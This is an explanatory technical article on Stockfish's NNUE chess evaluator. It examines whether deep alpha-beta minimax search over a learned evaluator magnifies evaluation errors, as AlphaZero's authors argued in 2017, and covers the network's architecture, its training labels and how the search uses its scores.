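# Stockfish NNUE: deep alpha-beta search over a small learned evaluator

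## The chess engine and the claim it tests

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move, usually with a number for how good the position is. Stockfish, a free and open-source engine developed by volunteers, is among the strongest ever made. Like most engines, it combines an *evaluator* with a search. The evaluator is a function that scores a position without looking ahead. Programmers call that score the *static evaluation* and usually express it in pawns, so +1.0 means an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn. The search plays out moves and replies on an internal board, uses the evaluator to score the positions it reaches, and works back from those scores to choose a move.

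For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the evaluator by hand. Since August 2020 Stockfish has used NNUE (short for efficiently updatable neural network), a small network that learns its scores from examples. Its search still looks deep and passes up the best score it finds. Three years earlier DeepMind, the London AI company that built the game-playing program AlphaZero, had argued that a learned evaluator makes occasional large mistakes, and that a search that always takes the best score carries the largest of them up to the decision, while a search that takes averages smooths them out. If that is right, Stockfish should play worse because of its design, but it doesn't obviously do so. This leaves open whether a safe search over learned scores needs averaging at all, and how much a single engine's success can prove about that.

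### Two backup rules on a small tree

Suppose the engine plays White and has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. One move by one player is a *ply*, so a search of all these moves and replies is two plies deep. The search ends in four positions, called *leaves*, and the evaluator scores each one.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score at the leaf, for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | first | +0.3 |
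| A | second | +0.5 |
| B | first | +2.0 |
| B | second | −1.0 |

To choose between A and B the engine needs a score for each of them. A *backup rule* turns the scores of successor positions into a score for the position before them. *Minimax* is the rule that takes the lowest score when the opponent is to move and the highest when the engine is. Black will pick the reply that hurts most, so A is worth +0.3 and B is worth −1.0, and the root (the position actually on the board) gets the better of the two, +0.3. *Pruning Game Tree by Rollouts* defines the minimax value of any position *s* like this:

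$$V(s)=\begin{cases}R(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is a leaf}\\ \max_{c\in C(s)}V(c) & \text{if the engine is to move}\\ \min_{c\in C(s)}V(c) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here *R(s)* is the score at a leaf and *C(s)* is the set of positions one move further on. The root takes the score of one leaf, as the engine programmer Daniel Shawul put it in the forum thread *comparing minimax and averaging MCTS with alphabeta rollouts*, so the formula doesn't blend scores. *Alpha-beta search*, which Stockfish uses, gets the same value with less work. Once it has scored A at +0.3 and found the reply that brings B down to −1.0, it can skip Black's other reply to B, because that reply couldn't make B the better move.

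An *averaging backup* takes the mean of the scores found below a position, weighted by how often the search visited each line. With equal weights it would blunder here: A would get +0.4 and B +0.5, so White would play B and Black would answer with the strong reply. The weights matter, then. AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows its tree one line at a time and returns more often to lines that look good for the player to move. If nine of ten visits below B go to Black's strong reply, B scores (2.0 − 9 × 1.0)/10 = −0.7, and A is the better move again. With 99 visits in a hundred the score would be −0.97, hardly different from minimax. (AlphaZero finally plays the move it has visited most, which is usually also the one with the best average.)

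### The statement of 2017

The argument about errors fills a short passage in the methods section of Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It starts from a contrast between two kinds of evaluator. Stockfish's evaluator at the time was linear:

$$v(s,w)=\phi(s)^{\top}w$$

The vector φ(*s*) lists features of the position, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and *w* holds a weight for each. The score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, so a given feature always adds the same amount, whatever the other features are. AlphaZero's deep network is non-linear, so what one feature contributes can depend on all the others. The authors wrote that this makes the network more powerful but "may also introduce spurious approximation errors". They wrote that these errors "tend to cancel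 out" when MCTS averages over a large subtree, whereas alpha-beta search "propagates the biggest approximation errors to the root of the subtree".

The small tree shows what they had in mind if it grows by one ply. After B and Black's strong reply, let White have nine continuations, each truly worth −1.0. The evaluator scores eight of them correctly and rates the ninth at +0.8. White is to move, so minimax takes the highest score, +0.8. Black's other reply still leads to +2.0, so B as a whole now gets +0.8 and beats A. One bad score out of nine has decided the move. If MCTS visits each of the nine positions once, their mean is −0.8; with one more visit to the +2.0 leaf, B averages −0.52 and White correctly stays with A. (Equal visits flatter averaging somewhat, since a real MCTS would be drawn back to the overrated continuation.)

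Taken literally, though, the sentence about minimax is too strong. Suppose the evaluator had overrated the +2.0 leaf by ten pawns. Nothing would change in the original tree, because Black would never go there. An error reaches the root only if the players' choices pass it up the tree, and even a large one can stop at the first ply. The authors also wrote that the network "may" introduce errors and that the errors "tend" to cancel, but they did not qualify their claim about what alpha-beta search does with those errors.

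A year later, *Science* published the full account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Its main text omits the passage and draws only one general conclusion about search, that AlphaZero's high performance with MCTS calls into question the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently superior in these games. This is a weaker claim than that minimax handles a network's errors badly. The omission doesn't imply a retraction, since the article moves much of its technical discussion to a supplement.

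### What AlphaZero's matches compared

Neither the 2017 paper nor the main text of the *Science* article reports an experiment that changes only the backup rule. Programmers noticed this quickly. In Shawul's thread, one quoted the passage and said it had no real justification. Another proposed testing it with an alpha-beta engine that takes its scores from the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero.

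What the authors did have was match results. These come in *Elo*, a rating scale on which only differences count. A lead of *d* points means an expected score per game of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

with a draw as half a point, so a lead of 100 points means about 64 percent. By coincidence that is almost exactly the result of AlphaZero's first match with Stockfish. The Chessprogramming wiki gives it as 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, or 64 points out of 100. In the longer match of 2018 Silver and colleagues report 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games, which works out at 57.5 percent and a lead of some 52 points.

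Those results show that one whole system beat another. The two systems differed in their backup rule, but also in their evaluators, hardware and speed. In 2017 AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. The difference in evaluators matters most for the question of errors. Stockfish 8, the opponent in 2017, used handcrafted features with weights that its developers had tuned partly by hand and partly by machine. DeepMind's own web account, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes the opponents in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as the "strongest hand-crafted engines". The *Science* article added games against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, two and a half years before Stockfish's neural network arrived. The matches therefore did not test minimax over a strong neural evaluator.

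The paper comes closest to testing the search in a plot of playing strength against thinking time. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did, and Silver and colleagues took this as evidence for MCTS. It might be, but the two programs differed in both evaluator and search, and a good evaluator with a slow search could plausibly produce the same pattern under either backup rule.

Silver and colleagues also had some historical evidence. They list several earlier programs that combined a neural network with alpha-beta search: NeuroChess, which won 13 percent of its games against GnuChess at a search depth of two; KnightCap, which reached master level; Giraffe, which played at about the level of an international master; and DeepChess, which played at the level of a strong grandmaster. None could compete with the best handcrafted engines. However, Silver and colleagues also note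 that the handcrafted engines were faster. A network that takes a long time to evaluate each position makes an alpha-beta search several plies shallower, and that alone could explain the gap, even without spurious errors.

Stockfish then removed most of that handicap. On 6 August 2020 the project merged NNUE, an evaluator that first appeared in shogi and runs efficiently on an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's announcement, the network supplied values to the same alpha-beta search as before, and the handwritten evaluator remained available. In an early test of 60,000 fast games, the network version scored 63 percent against the handwritten one, a lead of about 93 Elo. The developers deleted the handwritten evaluator in 2023. Version 19 also dropped a second, smaller network that had shared the evaluation since version 16.1, according to Stockfish's release notes. With NNUE, Stockfish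 combined deep alpha-beta search with a learned evaluator, a combination that AlphaZero's matches had lacked. But NNUE is far smaller than AlphaZero's network, and its errors may differ in size or kind.

### Two meanings of "exploited"

People who worry about maximising over a learned evaluator often say that the search "exploits" the evaluator's errors. They say the same of an opponent, so the word covers two different events that need separate names.

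In *error selection*, the engine chooses a move because the evaluator overrates a position that the move leads to. This can happen without any opponent intending it. For example, an ending with king, bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone king is a draw if the bishop is on the wrong colour to control the pawn's promotion square and the lone king can settle in that corner. A simple count of material still puts the stronger side about four pawns ahead. An engine that relies on this count will choose an exchange that leads to the drawn ending, scored at +4, over a winning line scored at +3.

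One of the 2017 games may contain a subtler case. Stockfish, with Black, was a pawn ahead after nine moves and lost in 117. In the web account, Silver and colleagues note that AlphaZero seems to give less weight to material than other engines do, and gives it up early for gains that come much later. Stockfish may therefore have taken the pawn because its evaluator overrated it, but this is a guess, since the paper prints the moves without Stockfish's scores and the game lasted another 108 moves. Errors are easier to establish in endgames with very few pieces, because a *tablebase*, a database of the exact result of every such position, shows which moves are wrong. Haque (2021), in a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, used endgames of three to five pieces to measure the wrong moves of Leela Chess Zero, both for its network alone and with full search. Leela's search averages evaluations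 instead of using minimax, so minimax can't be the cause of the errors that remain with search.

*Adversarial exploitation* requires an opponent who wins by steering the game into positions that the engine misjudges. For example, a player might run the engine at home and find that it overrates an extra piece when the pawns are locked together. In the game, the player sacrifices a knight, locks the pawns and moves pieces back and forth. The engine evaluates its position as winning, so it avoids the draw by repetition, opens the position in front of its own king to make progress, and loses. AlphaZero did not do this to Stockfish. It had trained only against itself, and if it reached positions that Stockfish misjudged, it did so because its own evaluation favored them.

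The 2017 argument concerns only error selection, and ordinary games are reasonable evidence on that, since an engine that keeps choosing overrated positions will lose points to one that doesn't. They are poor evidence on adversarial exploitation, because tournament opponents play the moves they think best and do not spend months looking for one engine's blind spots. An engine could top every rating list and still have a weakness that a determined opponent could exploit repeatedly. Finding such a weakness would not settle the dispute about backup rules unless someone also showed that an averaging search over the same evaluator avoids it.

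## How the neural network scores a position and how it is trained

Stockfish's network comes from shogi. Yu Nasu designed it for a program that was due to play in the 2018 World Computer Shogi Championship, and described it in a short document for the event, *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018). Most of the strongest shogi programs of the time used a linear evaluator with one weight for every arrangement of three pieces; Stockfish's evaluator in 2017 was also linear. After a move, the shogi program only had to subtract a few weights and add a few others, which made the evaluator very fast. Deep networks like AlphaZero's can express more than a sum of weights, but they need a lot of computing power. Apart from AlphaZero, Nasu knew of no shogi program that had matched the top ones with such a network.

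Nasu wanted a non-linear evaluator that was as fast as the linear one and could score positions one at a time on an ordinary processor (CPU). This suits alpha-beta search, which often can't choose the next position until it has scored the last one, and Nasu recommended the network for minimax searches with pruning. Less than five months earlier, Silver and colleagues had warned about combining a non-linear evaluator with this kind of search. Nasu chose the layer sizes so that the program would search about as many positions per second as with the linear evaluator. The document contains no experiments, and Nasu referred readers to the championship for evidence of the network's strength.

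### From the board to a score

The first network in Stockfish, from August 2020, has the same structure with chess inputs. Each input represents the player's own king on one square and another piece on another square, for instance "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3", and is 1 if both are there and 0 otherwise. The king can be on any of 64 squares. The other piece also has 64 possible squares and can be one of ten kinds (pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen, the player's or the opponent's). Each king square also has one unused input left over from shogi, where captured pieces can return to the board, so the total is 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024, according to the wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*.

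The network has one such set of inputs for each player, describing the board from that player's side. At most 30 inputs in a set can be 1, because a chess game starts with 30 pieces other than kings.

Every input has a column of 256 weights. For each player, the first layer takes the columns of all inputs that are 1 and adds them to a fixed vector *b*:

$$v=b+\sum_{j:\,x_j=1}W_j$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*-th input, *W<sub>j</sub>* is its column, and *v* holds the 256 sums. The two players' sets share the same weights. The network then clips each sum to the range 0 to 127. It puts the 256 clipped sums of the player to move in front of the opponent's 256 and passes all 512 numbers through three more layers.

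| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (once for each player) | 41,024 | 256 | 10,502,144 |
| Second | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| Third | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Last | 32 | 1 | 32 |

Ronald de Man, who ported the network to another engine, describes the arithmetic in the same article. The second and third layers multiply their inputs by their weights, add up the products and a constant, divide by 64 and again clip the result to between 0 and 127. The last layer produces a single number, and dividing it by 16 gives the network's score. Stockfish then added a small bonus for the player to move and shrank the score towards zero as the game approached the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

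The inputs leave out some facts, such as whether a king may still castle. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, this does little harm because the engine searches very deeply and needs only a quick estimate at the leaves.

Without clipping, the four layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Suppose one of the 256 sums is 40 and a knight move raises it by 13. The later layers then receive 53 instead of 40. If the other pieces had brought the same sum to −30, the move would raise it to −17. Both values are clipped to 0, so the move would have no effect through that sum. A piece's contribution therefore depends on where the other pieces stand. Silver and colleagues suspected that this property produces spurious errors, so their argument also applies to NNUE, despite its small size.

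### What a move costs

Let White's king stand on g1 and Black's on g8, and let White move a knight from f3 to e5 without capturing anything. In White's set, the input for "king g1, own knight f3" changes from 1 to 0 and the input for "king g1, own knight e5" changes from 0 to 1. In Black's set, two inputs for an enemy knight change in the same way. All the others keep their values, so Nasu's update rule comes down to

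$$v_{\text{new}}=v_{\text{old}}-W_{\text{f3}}+W_{\text{e5}}$$

once for each player. That makes four columns of 256 weights, or 1,024 additions and subtractions. Adding up 30 columns for both players from scratch would take 15,360, and multiplying out the whole table of weights, zeros included, would take about 21 million. A capture costs one more subtraction for each player. When the search takes a move back, the same steps work in reverse.

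A king move takes more computation. Every input in White's set includes the square of White's king, so if that king goes from g1 to h1, all the inputs that were 1 become 0 and a new group becomes 1. The engine then has to add up as many as 30 columns again. Black's sums don't change in this first design, because White's king is not one of the ten kinds of piece in Black's set.

To speed this up further, the network stores the first layer's weights as 16-bit integers and the later layers' weights as 8-bit integers. A CPU with AVX2 instructions, which most desktop machines have, can add sixteen 16-bit numbers in one step, so the arithmetic for the knight move takes 64 steps. It can also multiply 32 pairs of 8-bit numbers at once. The clipping stops at 127 because that is the largest value a signed 8-bit integer can hold. Using integers adds some rounding error to every score.

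The later layers can't use the same shortcut, since a single move may change a large share of the 512 numbers they receive. They require 17,440 multiplications at every evaluation, far more than the update for the knight move, so Nasu kept them small. A graphics processor wouldn't help, because sending it one position at a time takes too long for so little work, according to the article *Stockfish NNUE*.

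Leela Chess Zero searches far fewer positions than Stockfish but does much more computation on each. In the early days of NNUE, cp4space put the speeds at about 100 million positions a second for Stockfish with its handwritten evaluator, 50 million with the network, and 40,000 for Leela. One size of network that Leela used in its early years has 20 blocks of two convolutional layers with 256 channels each. It has some 24 million weights, a little over twice as many as NNUE, but it applies nearly every weight to all 64 squares. One evaluation therefore takes about 1.5 billion multiplications, some 80,000 times the arithmetic that NNUE needs after a quiet move. Leela's later networks are larger. The gap in speed is smaller than the gap in arithmetic because Leela runs on graphics processors.

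### Larger networks and new inputs

Since an update touches only a few columns, the developers could widen the first layer without slowing the engine in proportion. Stockfish 14, in 2021, had 45,056 inputs per player and 520 sums, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The inputs now included the kings as pieces, so a king move also changes two inputs in the opponent's set. In September 2023 Linmiao Xu widened the layer from 2,048 sums to 2,560 and measured a loss of about 12 percent in speed, as the developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* (2023) records. (The site tests new builds of Stockfish and reprints the notes that come with them.)

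A source file that Stockfish published in 2025 defines a network with 3,072 sums, followed by layers with 15 and 32 outputs. These later layers come in eight versions, and the engine picks one based on the number of pieces on the board. So the network grew almost entirely at the front, where the arithmetic is fastest.

The second layer takes less time to compute when more of the clipped sums are 0, because the engine can skip those. In August 2026 the developers changed the training procedure, mainly to save time and memory, and the share of zeros fell from over 60 percent to about half. The new network was slower but more accurate, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) states that the cause is unclear.

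Until late 2025 the inputs recorded only where pieces stood, so the small later layers had to compute from the two squares whether a knight attacked a bishop. Stockfish 18 added *threat inputs*, which cover pairs of pieces. Each is 1 when the first piece attacks the square of the second, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). In the example above, if Black has a bishop on d7, the knight's arrival on e5 turns on the input for "White knight e5 attacks Black bishop d7". The idea appeared first in three smaller engines, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, and adapting it to Stockfish took more than half a year.

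Threat inputs add work to each update, because one move can open or close several lines of attack at once. In February 2026 the developers removed the threats against kings, which saved 13 megabytes and about 0.8 updates per move (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026). In April they added inputs for pawns that block each other head-on (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, 2026). The architecture in Stockfish 19, SFNNv16, drops further redundant threats and adds inputs for pairs of pawns. A static evaluation can easily be wrong by several pawns when a piece can simply be taken, and the network now gets the attack as an input, so threat inputs plausibly affect the errors that matter for the 2017 argument.

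Version 19 also added quantization-aware training. Training normally uses fractional values and rounds them to integers only at the end, when the other weights can no longer adjust to compensate. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the weights are still changing, so it can reduce the rounding error, though not the error from having so few weights after the first layer.

### Scores, results and the loss

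Training shows the network many positions, each with a label, and adjusts the weights so that the network's scores come closer to the labels. It does not compare the scores directly, in pawns, but first converts them to an expected result between 0 (a loss) and 1 (a win):

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s/k}}$$

With the score *s* in hundredths of a pawn and *k* = 400, a lead of one pawn gives 0.56, four pawns give 0.73 and ten give 0.92. The page *sable chess net*, on the network of another engine, uses this curve and states its loss in full. In general form it is

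$$L=\Big(p(\hat s)-\big[\lambda\,p(s)+(1-\lambda)\,r\big]\Big)^2$$

where *ŝ* is the network's score, *s* is the score in the label and *r* is the result of the game that the position came from (1, ½ or 0). The parameter λ sets the mix. Jon Dart, who wrote the engine Arasan, explains in the forum thread *NNUE* that λ = 1 means training on scores only and λ = 0 on results only. Stockfish's own loss has varied in its details but has the same ingredients. Its developers used λ = 0.8 in August 2021, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021), and Xu's recipe of 2023 starts at 1.0 and ends at 0.7.

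If a position is labelled +1.0 and White, the player to move, went on to win the game, the target with λ = 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.69. The target would be 0.54 if the game had been a draw and 0.39 if White had lost. A single result is a crude measure of a position 60 moves earlier, but it adds information that a search score may lack. If a kind of position scores +1.0 but keeps ending in draws, the results lower the network's score for it.

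(There is also a practical matter of units. Gary Linscott, one of the authors of the current training program, got reasonable scores only after multiplying the network's output by 600 when computing the loss. Otherwise, as Linscott, in *Pytorch NNUE training*, explains, the last layer has to learn huge weights.)

Because the curve flattens at both ends, an error of a given size in pawns adds much less to the loss when one side is far ahead than when the position is equal. Scoring an equal position at +1 adds about 16 times as much as scoring a +10 position at +11. This is sensible for an engine because the exact score of a lost position doesn't matter.

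The loss also averages over positions, which fits poorly with a search that takes the best score, because such a search can single out rare large errors in a way that the loss does not. Suppose one network is off by 0.02 in expected result at every position, and another is perfect except at one position in 10,000, where it is off by 0.9. The average loss is 0.0004 for the first and about 0.00008 for the second. Training would favour the second network because its loss is about five times lower, but a search through millions of positions would meet its large errors hundreds of times.

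The choice of training positions can make up for some of this. In 2021 a participant in Apostol's thread *NNUE training set generation* wrote that the best recent networks had come from mixing Leela's games with positions where the static evaluation and the result of a search disagree, which programmers nicknamed the "wrong" set. Such a set puts extra weight on the evaluator's mistakes, but only those that a fairly short search can expose. Xu's 2023 list of training files still includes names such as "wrongIsRight", which suggests that the practice continued.

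The developers also leave some positions out of training. Dart recommends a setting that skips positions where the move played is a capture or the king is in check. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a queen ahead until the other recaptures, so the position is labelled equal even though that side appears to be winning. The page *sable chess net* explains that training on such positions teaches the network to imitate a search, which it cannot do. In play, Stockfish normally resolves pending captures before it takes the network's score, so the filter matches how the engine uses the network. Because of the filter, the network's scores in the middle of a tactical sequence have little training data behind them. Xu's recipe also skips the first 12 plies of each game in the second stage of training and the first 28 in the last.

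A low loss doesn't guarantee strong play, so Stockfish's training software lets successive versions of a network play games and ranks them by their results.

### From Stockfish's searches to Leela's data

In 2020 the labels came from Stockfish itself. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes them as evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". The engine played against itself while the software recorded positions and scores, according to the wiki text in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. At first the search behind the scores used the handwritten evaluator. Once a network existed, the developers could use it in the search to produce better labels for the next network. A comment under cp4space's article says they were already doing this for the networks that followed the merge.

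Stockfish got Leela's data through an April Fools' joke. In 2021 a Leela developer known as "borg" thought of putting a Stockfish-style engine inside Leela, with an NNUE network trained on a few days of Leela's games. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes how this led to a converter from Leela's training format to Stockfish's, and the converted games were added to Stockfish's collection. On 14 June 2021 Stockfish switched to a network trained on Leela data. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) celebrates the switch as the first concrete result of the two projects' cooperation.

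According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela contributed billions of positions to Stockfish 14, which came out a few weeks later. Connor McMonigle, who developed the engine Seer, wrote in Apostol's thread that Leela had supplied the labels for most of the positions, while the rest came from Stockfish's games against itself at a fixed search depth.

Leela's data replaced data from Stockfish's own searches gradually. In August 2021, training began with a file whose name suggests Stockfish searches nine plies deep. Xu's 2023 recipe has six stages. The file names in the first suggest searches of 5,000 positions each, and the later stages use Leela's data. The Stockfish project reports using over 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data for version 18, and hundreds of billions of positions for version 19, all "consistently rescored using a strong Leela net".

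### Whether averaging enters through the labels

This history suggests an objection to treating Stockfish as a test of the 2017 claim. Leela's search averages evaluations, so if Stockfish's network learns from Leela's scores, the averaging that Silver and colleagues thought necessary may take place before the game begins, with alpha-beta search merely using the cleaned-up result. Testing this requires looking at how each kind of label is produced.

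| Label | Where Stockfish used it | How the score arises | Averaging in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish search | all labels in 2020; first training stage in 2023 | alpha-beta search | none |
| Leela game data | from June 2021 | Leela's search, value of the best move | yes, below that move |
| Rescoring with a Leela network | version 19 | the network alone, or a search with it | none if the network alone |
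| Game result | share of 1 − λ | outcome of one game | none |

The objection is strongest for the second row. Leela's training files hold two moves for each position, the one Leela played and the one its search considered best, with an evaluation for each. The two moves often differ because Leela plays some moves at random in its training games for variety. According to Leela's developers, the converter records the best move's evaluation by default. Leela's search computed that evaluation by averaging, so the objection is correct for these labels. McMonigle describes the data for version 14 as nearly raw Leela data, which suggests that the objection applies there too, and the "evaluation data" for version 18 is probably similar.

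Even so, the converter takes the value of the best move at the top of the tree and averages only below that, where Leela's visits are already concentrated on the best replies. In the small tree from the first section, suppose nine of every ten visits below each move go to Black's stronger reply. Move A is then worth +0.32 and move B −0.70, so the label is +0.32, compared with +0.30 under minimax. If the search visited A and B equally often, averaging over the whole tree would give −0.19.

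How far could such labels protect an alpha-beta search? The error of the network at a position *s* has two parts:

$$\hat v(s)-v^{*}(s)=\big[\hat v(s)-y(s)\big]+\big[y(s)-v^{*}(s)\big]$$

Here *v̂* is the network's score, *y* is the label and *v*\* is the true value. The first bracket is the network's error in reproducing its label, which better labels can't remove. It arises because a few small layers have to approximate the result of a long search or a very large network, and their output is rounded to integers. The second bracket is the error in the label itself, which averaging in Leela's search may reduce. During a game, the search maximises over scores that contain both errors, at positions that were mostly never in the training data. If maximising over a learned evaluator were enough by itself to ruin play, the first error should be enough to ruin it.

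Training also averages the labels to some extent, whether alpha-beta search or MCTS produced them. A squared loss pulls the network towards the mean label of all the positions it can't tell apart. If 99 such positions have a label of −1.0 and one has a mistaken +0.8, the network's output for them settles near −0.98. This averaging doesn't remove errors that many similar positions share. If Leela's network overrates a whole family of blocked positions, averaging over the search tree doesn't help much either, because most of the positions in the tree belong to the same family.

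Averaged labels could still have one advantage. An alpha-beta label comes from a maximising search, so it may contain an error that the search selected. If such errors run in the same direction across many similar positions, the network will learn them. Averaged labels should be less affected, so the source of the labels can matter.

The third row of the table is uncertain because the Stockfish project does not specify whether "rescored" means evaluating each position once with the Leela network or running a search with it. A single evaluation is more likely, since a search would take far more computation. At cp4space's old figure of 40,000 evaluations a second, one machine would need about 58 days to evaluate 200 billion positions once. With a search of 800 evaluations per position, the number AlphaZero used per move in its training games, the same machine would need about 127 years. Faster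 hardware and many volunteers would shorten both times, and a larger network would lengthen them, but the search would still take 800 times as long.

If each version 19 label came from a single evaluation by Leela's large network, no averaging over a tree was involved, and any spurious error in that evaluation went straight into the label. The objection would then have to rest on how Leela's network was trained. It learned from Leela's own games and searches, so averaging played a part in its training. That may help explain why it evaluates positions well, but it would not mean that anything cancels Stockfish's errors when Stockfish searches. If each label came from a search, version 19 belongs with the Leela game data in the second row, and the points made there about the two parts of the error apply to it too.

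Some of the training signal comes from alpha-beta search. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240820-1859* (2024) reports that in August 2024 the developers made a new main network by tuning the weights of earlier ones with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). This method makes two versions of a network by shifting many weights at random in opposite directions, has them play each other, and moves the weights towards the winner's. Weights that produce falsely attractive scores lose games, so SPSA can correct the overestimates that a maximising search brings out, if they are common enough to affect results.

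The networks from before June 2021 are the clearest evidence against the objection. Their labels came from alpha-beta searches, not Leela, and the first of these networks already clearly beat the handwritten evaluator under the same kind of search. A learned evaluator therefore didn't need averaged labels to work well with minimax, at least at that level of strength. It is harder to say how much averaged labels added later, because the architecture, the training software and the data all changed within a few weeks in 2021. The improvement in Stockfish 14 can't be credited to Leela's labels alone. Measuring their effect would require training the same network twice on the same positions, once with labels from alpha-beta searches and once with labels from averaging searches that use the same evaluator and the same amount of computation, then having the two networks play each other under Stockfish's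 search.

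## How alpha-beta search uses the network's scores

Before each move, Stockfish's search collects millions of scores from the network. Most only rule out lines, and the score of a single leaf decides the move, which worried Silver and colleagues in 2017. Stockfish's search also follows exchanges to their end, skips most branches based on guesses, and adjusts the network's scores using what earlier searches found. Each of these steps changes which errors can reach the root.

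### Alpha-beta and its cost

Alpha-beta search carries two numbers down the tree. Alpha is the score that the engine can already secure with the moves it has searched. Beta is the score to which the opponent can already hold it. If a position turns out to lie outside the range between them, one of the players will avoid it, and the search can leave it at once. McAllester (2020), in *What About alpha-beta?*, gives the procedure in a few lines of code. With a line added for leaves it looks like this:

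```
max_value(s, alpha, beta):            # engine to move
    if s is a leaf: return score(s)
    value = alpha
    for each successor c of s:
        value = max(value, min_value(c, value, beta))
        if value >= beta: stop
    return value

min_value(s, alpha, beta):            # opponent to move
    if s is a leaf: return score(s)
    value = beta
    for each successor c of s:
        value = min(value, max_value(c, alpha, value))
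        if value <= alpha: stop
    return value
```

The search begins at the root with alpha at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity. In the four-leaf tree from the first section, Black's replies to move A lead to +0.3 and +0.5, and Black's replies to move B lead to +2.0 and −1.0. Suppose the search tries Black's stronger reply to B (−1.0) first.

| Leaf | Alpha | Beta | Score | What the search now knows |
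|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | −∞ | +∞ | +0.3 | A is worth at most +0.3 |
| A, second reply | −∞ | +0.3 | +0.5 | A is worth exactly +0.3 |
| B, strong reply | +0.3 | +∞ | −1.0 | B is worth at most −1.0, so stop |

The search never scores the fourth leaf, and it doesn't need to. Whatever score *x* that leaf might have had, the root gets

$$\max\big(0.3,\ \min(-1.0,\,x)\big)=0.3$$

Alpha-beta therefore returns exactly the minimax value, which here is the score of one leaf, the position after A and Black's first reply. The search uses the scores +0.5 and −1.0 only to establish that neither player can do better. If the evaluator had overrated the deciding leaf by 0.1, the root's score would also be wrong by 0.1.

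With Black's replies to B in the other order, the search would have scored +2.0 first, found no reason to stop, and looked at all four leaves. How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order of the moves. McAllester describes the best case as the union of two strategies, one for each player, and the cost follows from that. To prove that White can get at least +0.3, the search needs only one move for White at each turn, but every reply by Black. To prove that White can't get more, it needs every move by White and one good reply to each. With *b* moves in every position and an even depth of *d* plies, each proof has *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> leaves, and they have one leaf in common:

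$$N_{\text{best}}=2\,b^{d/2}-1\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad N_{\text{full}}=b^{d}$$

For the small tree this gives three leaves instead of four. With 35 legal moves per position, typical of the middle of a game, an eight-ply search has about 2.3 trillion leaves without pruning and 3 million in the best case. At 50 million positions a second, the full search would take twelve and a half hours and the best case 0.06 seconds. Engines use the time saved to search deeper, and perfect ordering would let them look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

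### Finding the best move first

Stockfish uses *iterative deepening* to predict which move is likely to be best before it searches deeper. It searches one ply deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out, and starts each round with the best move from the round before. The repetition adds little time. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.9 (the square root of 35), all the earlier rounds together take about a fifth as long as the last one.

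Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so Stockfish also keeps a *transposition table*. For each position, the table stores the best move, the score, the depth of the search that produced the score, and the network's evaluation. In a copy of the search code from Stockfish (2025), an entry has three uses. Away from the main line, the engine can return the stored score without searching if the earlier search was deep enough. Otherwise, it tries the stored move first. It can also use the stored score instead of the static evaluation when deciding what to skip.

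Many stored scores are only bounds. In the table above, the search learned that B was worth at most −1.0 and stopped there. When a score instead reaches beta, programmers call it a *fail-high*. The true value may be higher, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Fail-High* explains, but the search doesn't need the exact value because the opponent already has a way to avoid the position.

*Principal variation search* relies on bounds for nearly the whole tree. Stockfish searches with the full range between alpha and beta only on the principal variation, the line it currently expects both players to follow. For every other move, it sets beta one unit above alpha. (The units are small. The 2025 code treats a score of 356 as roughly an even chance of winning, and recent versions display that score as +1.0.) This search shows only whether the move beats the best one so far, not by how much. It is much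 faster, according to slama.dev's *NNUEs, and Where to Find Them*, written by the developer of a smaller engine, but the engine has to search again if the move does beat the best one.

At the root, Stockfish starts each round with a narrow score range around a running average of the move's scores from earlier rounds, and widens the range if the result falls outside it. This average is taken over successive rounds, not over the tree below the move. Stockfish also uses it to compute an "optimism" value for the evaluation function, so the same position can get a slightly different score in another search.

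### Captures at the end of a line

When the planned depth runs out, Stockfish continues with a *quiescence search*, which follows only captures, or every way out of check if the king is under attack. Without it, the search could stop halfway through an exchange of queens and count one side as a queen ahead.

People often describe this as playing out the captures and then asking the network for a score, but the 2025 code works the other way round. In any position without a check, it takes the network's score first (or a stored one), since a player is free not to capture anything. Programmers call this *standing pat*. If the score already reaches beta, the search returns. Otherwise the engine tries captures to see whether one of them does better. Leaving out cutoffs, the value of a position is

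$$q(s)=\max\Big(\hat v(s),\ \max_{c\in K(s)}\big[-q(c)\big]\Big)$$

where *v̂(s)* is the network's score for the player to move and *K(s)* is the set of positions that a capture leads to. The minus sign appears because the opponent is to move there.

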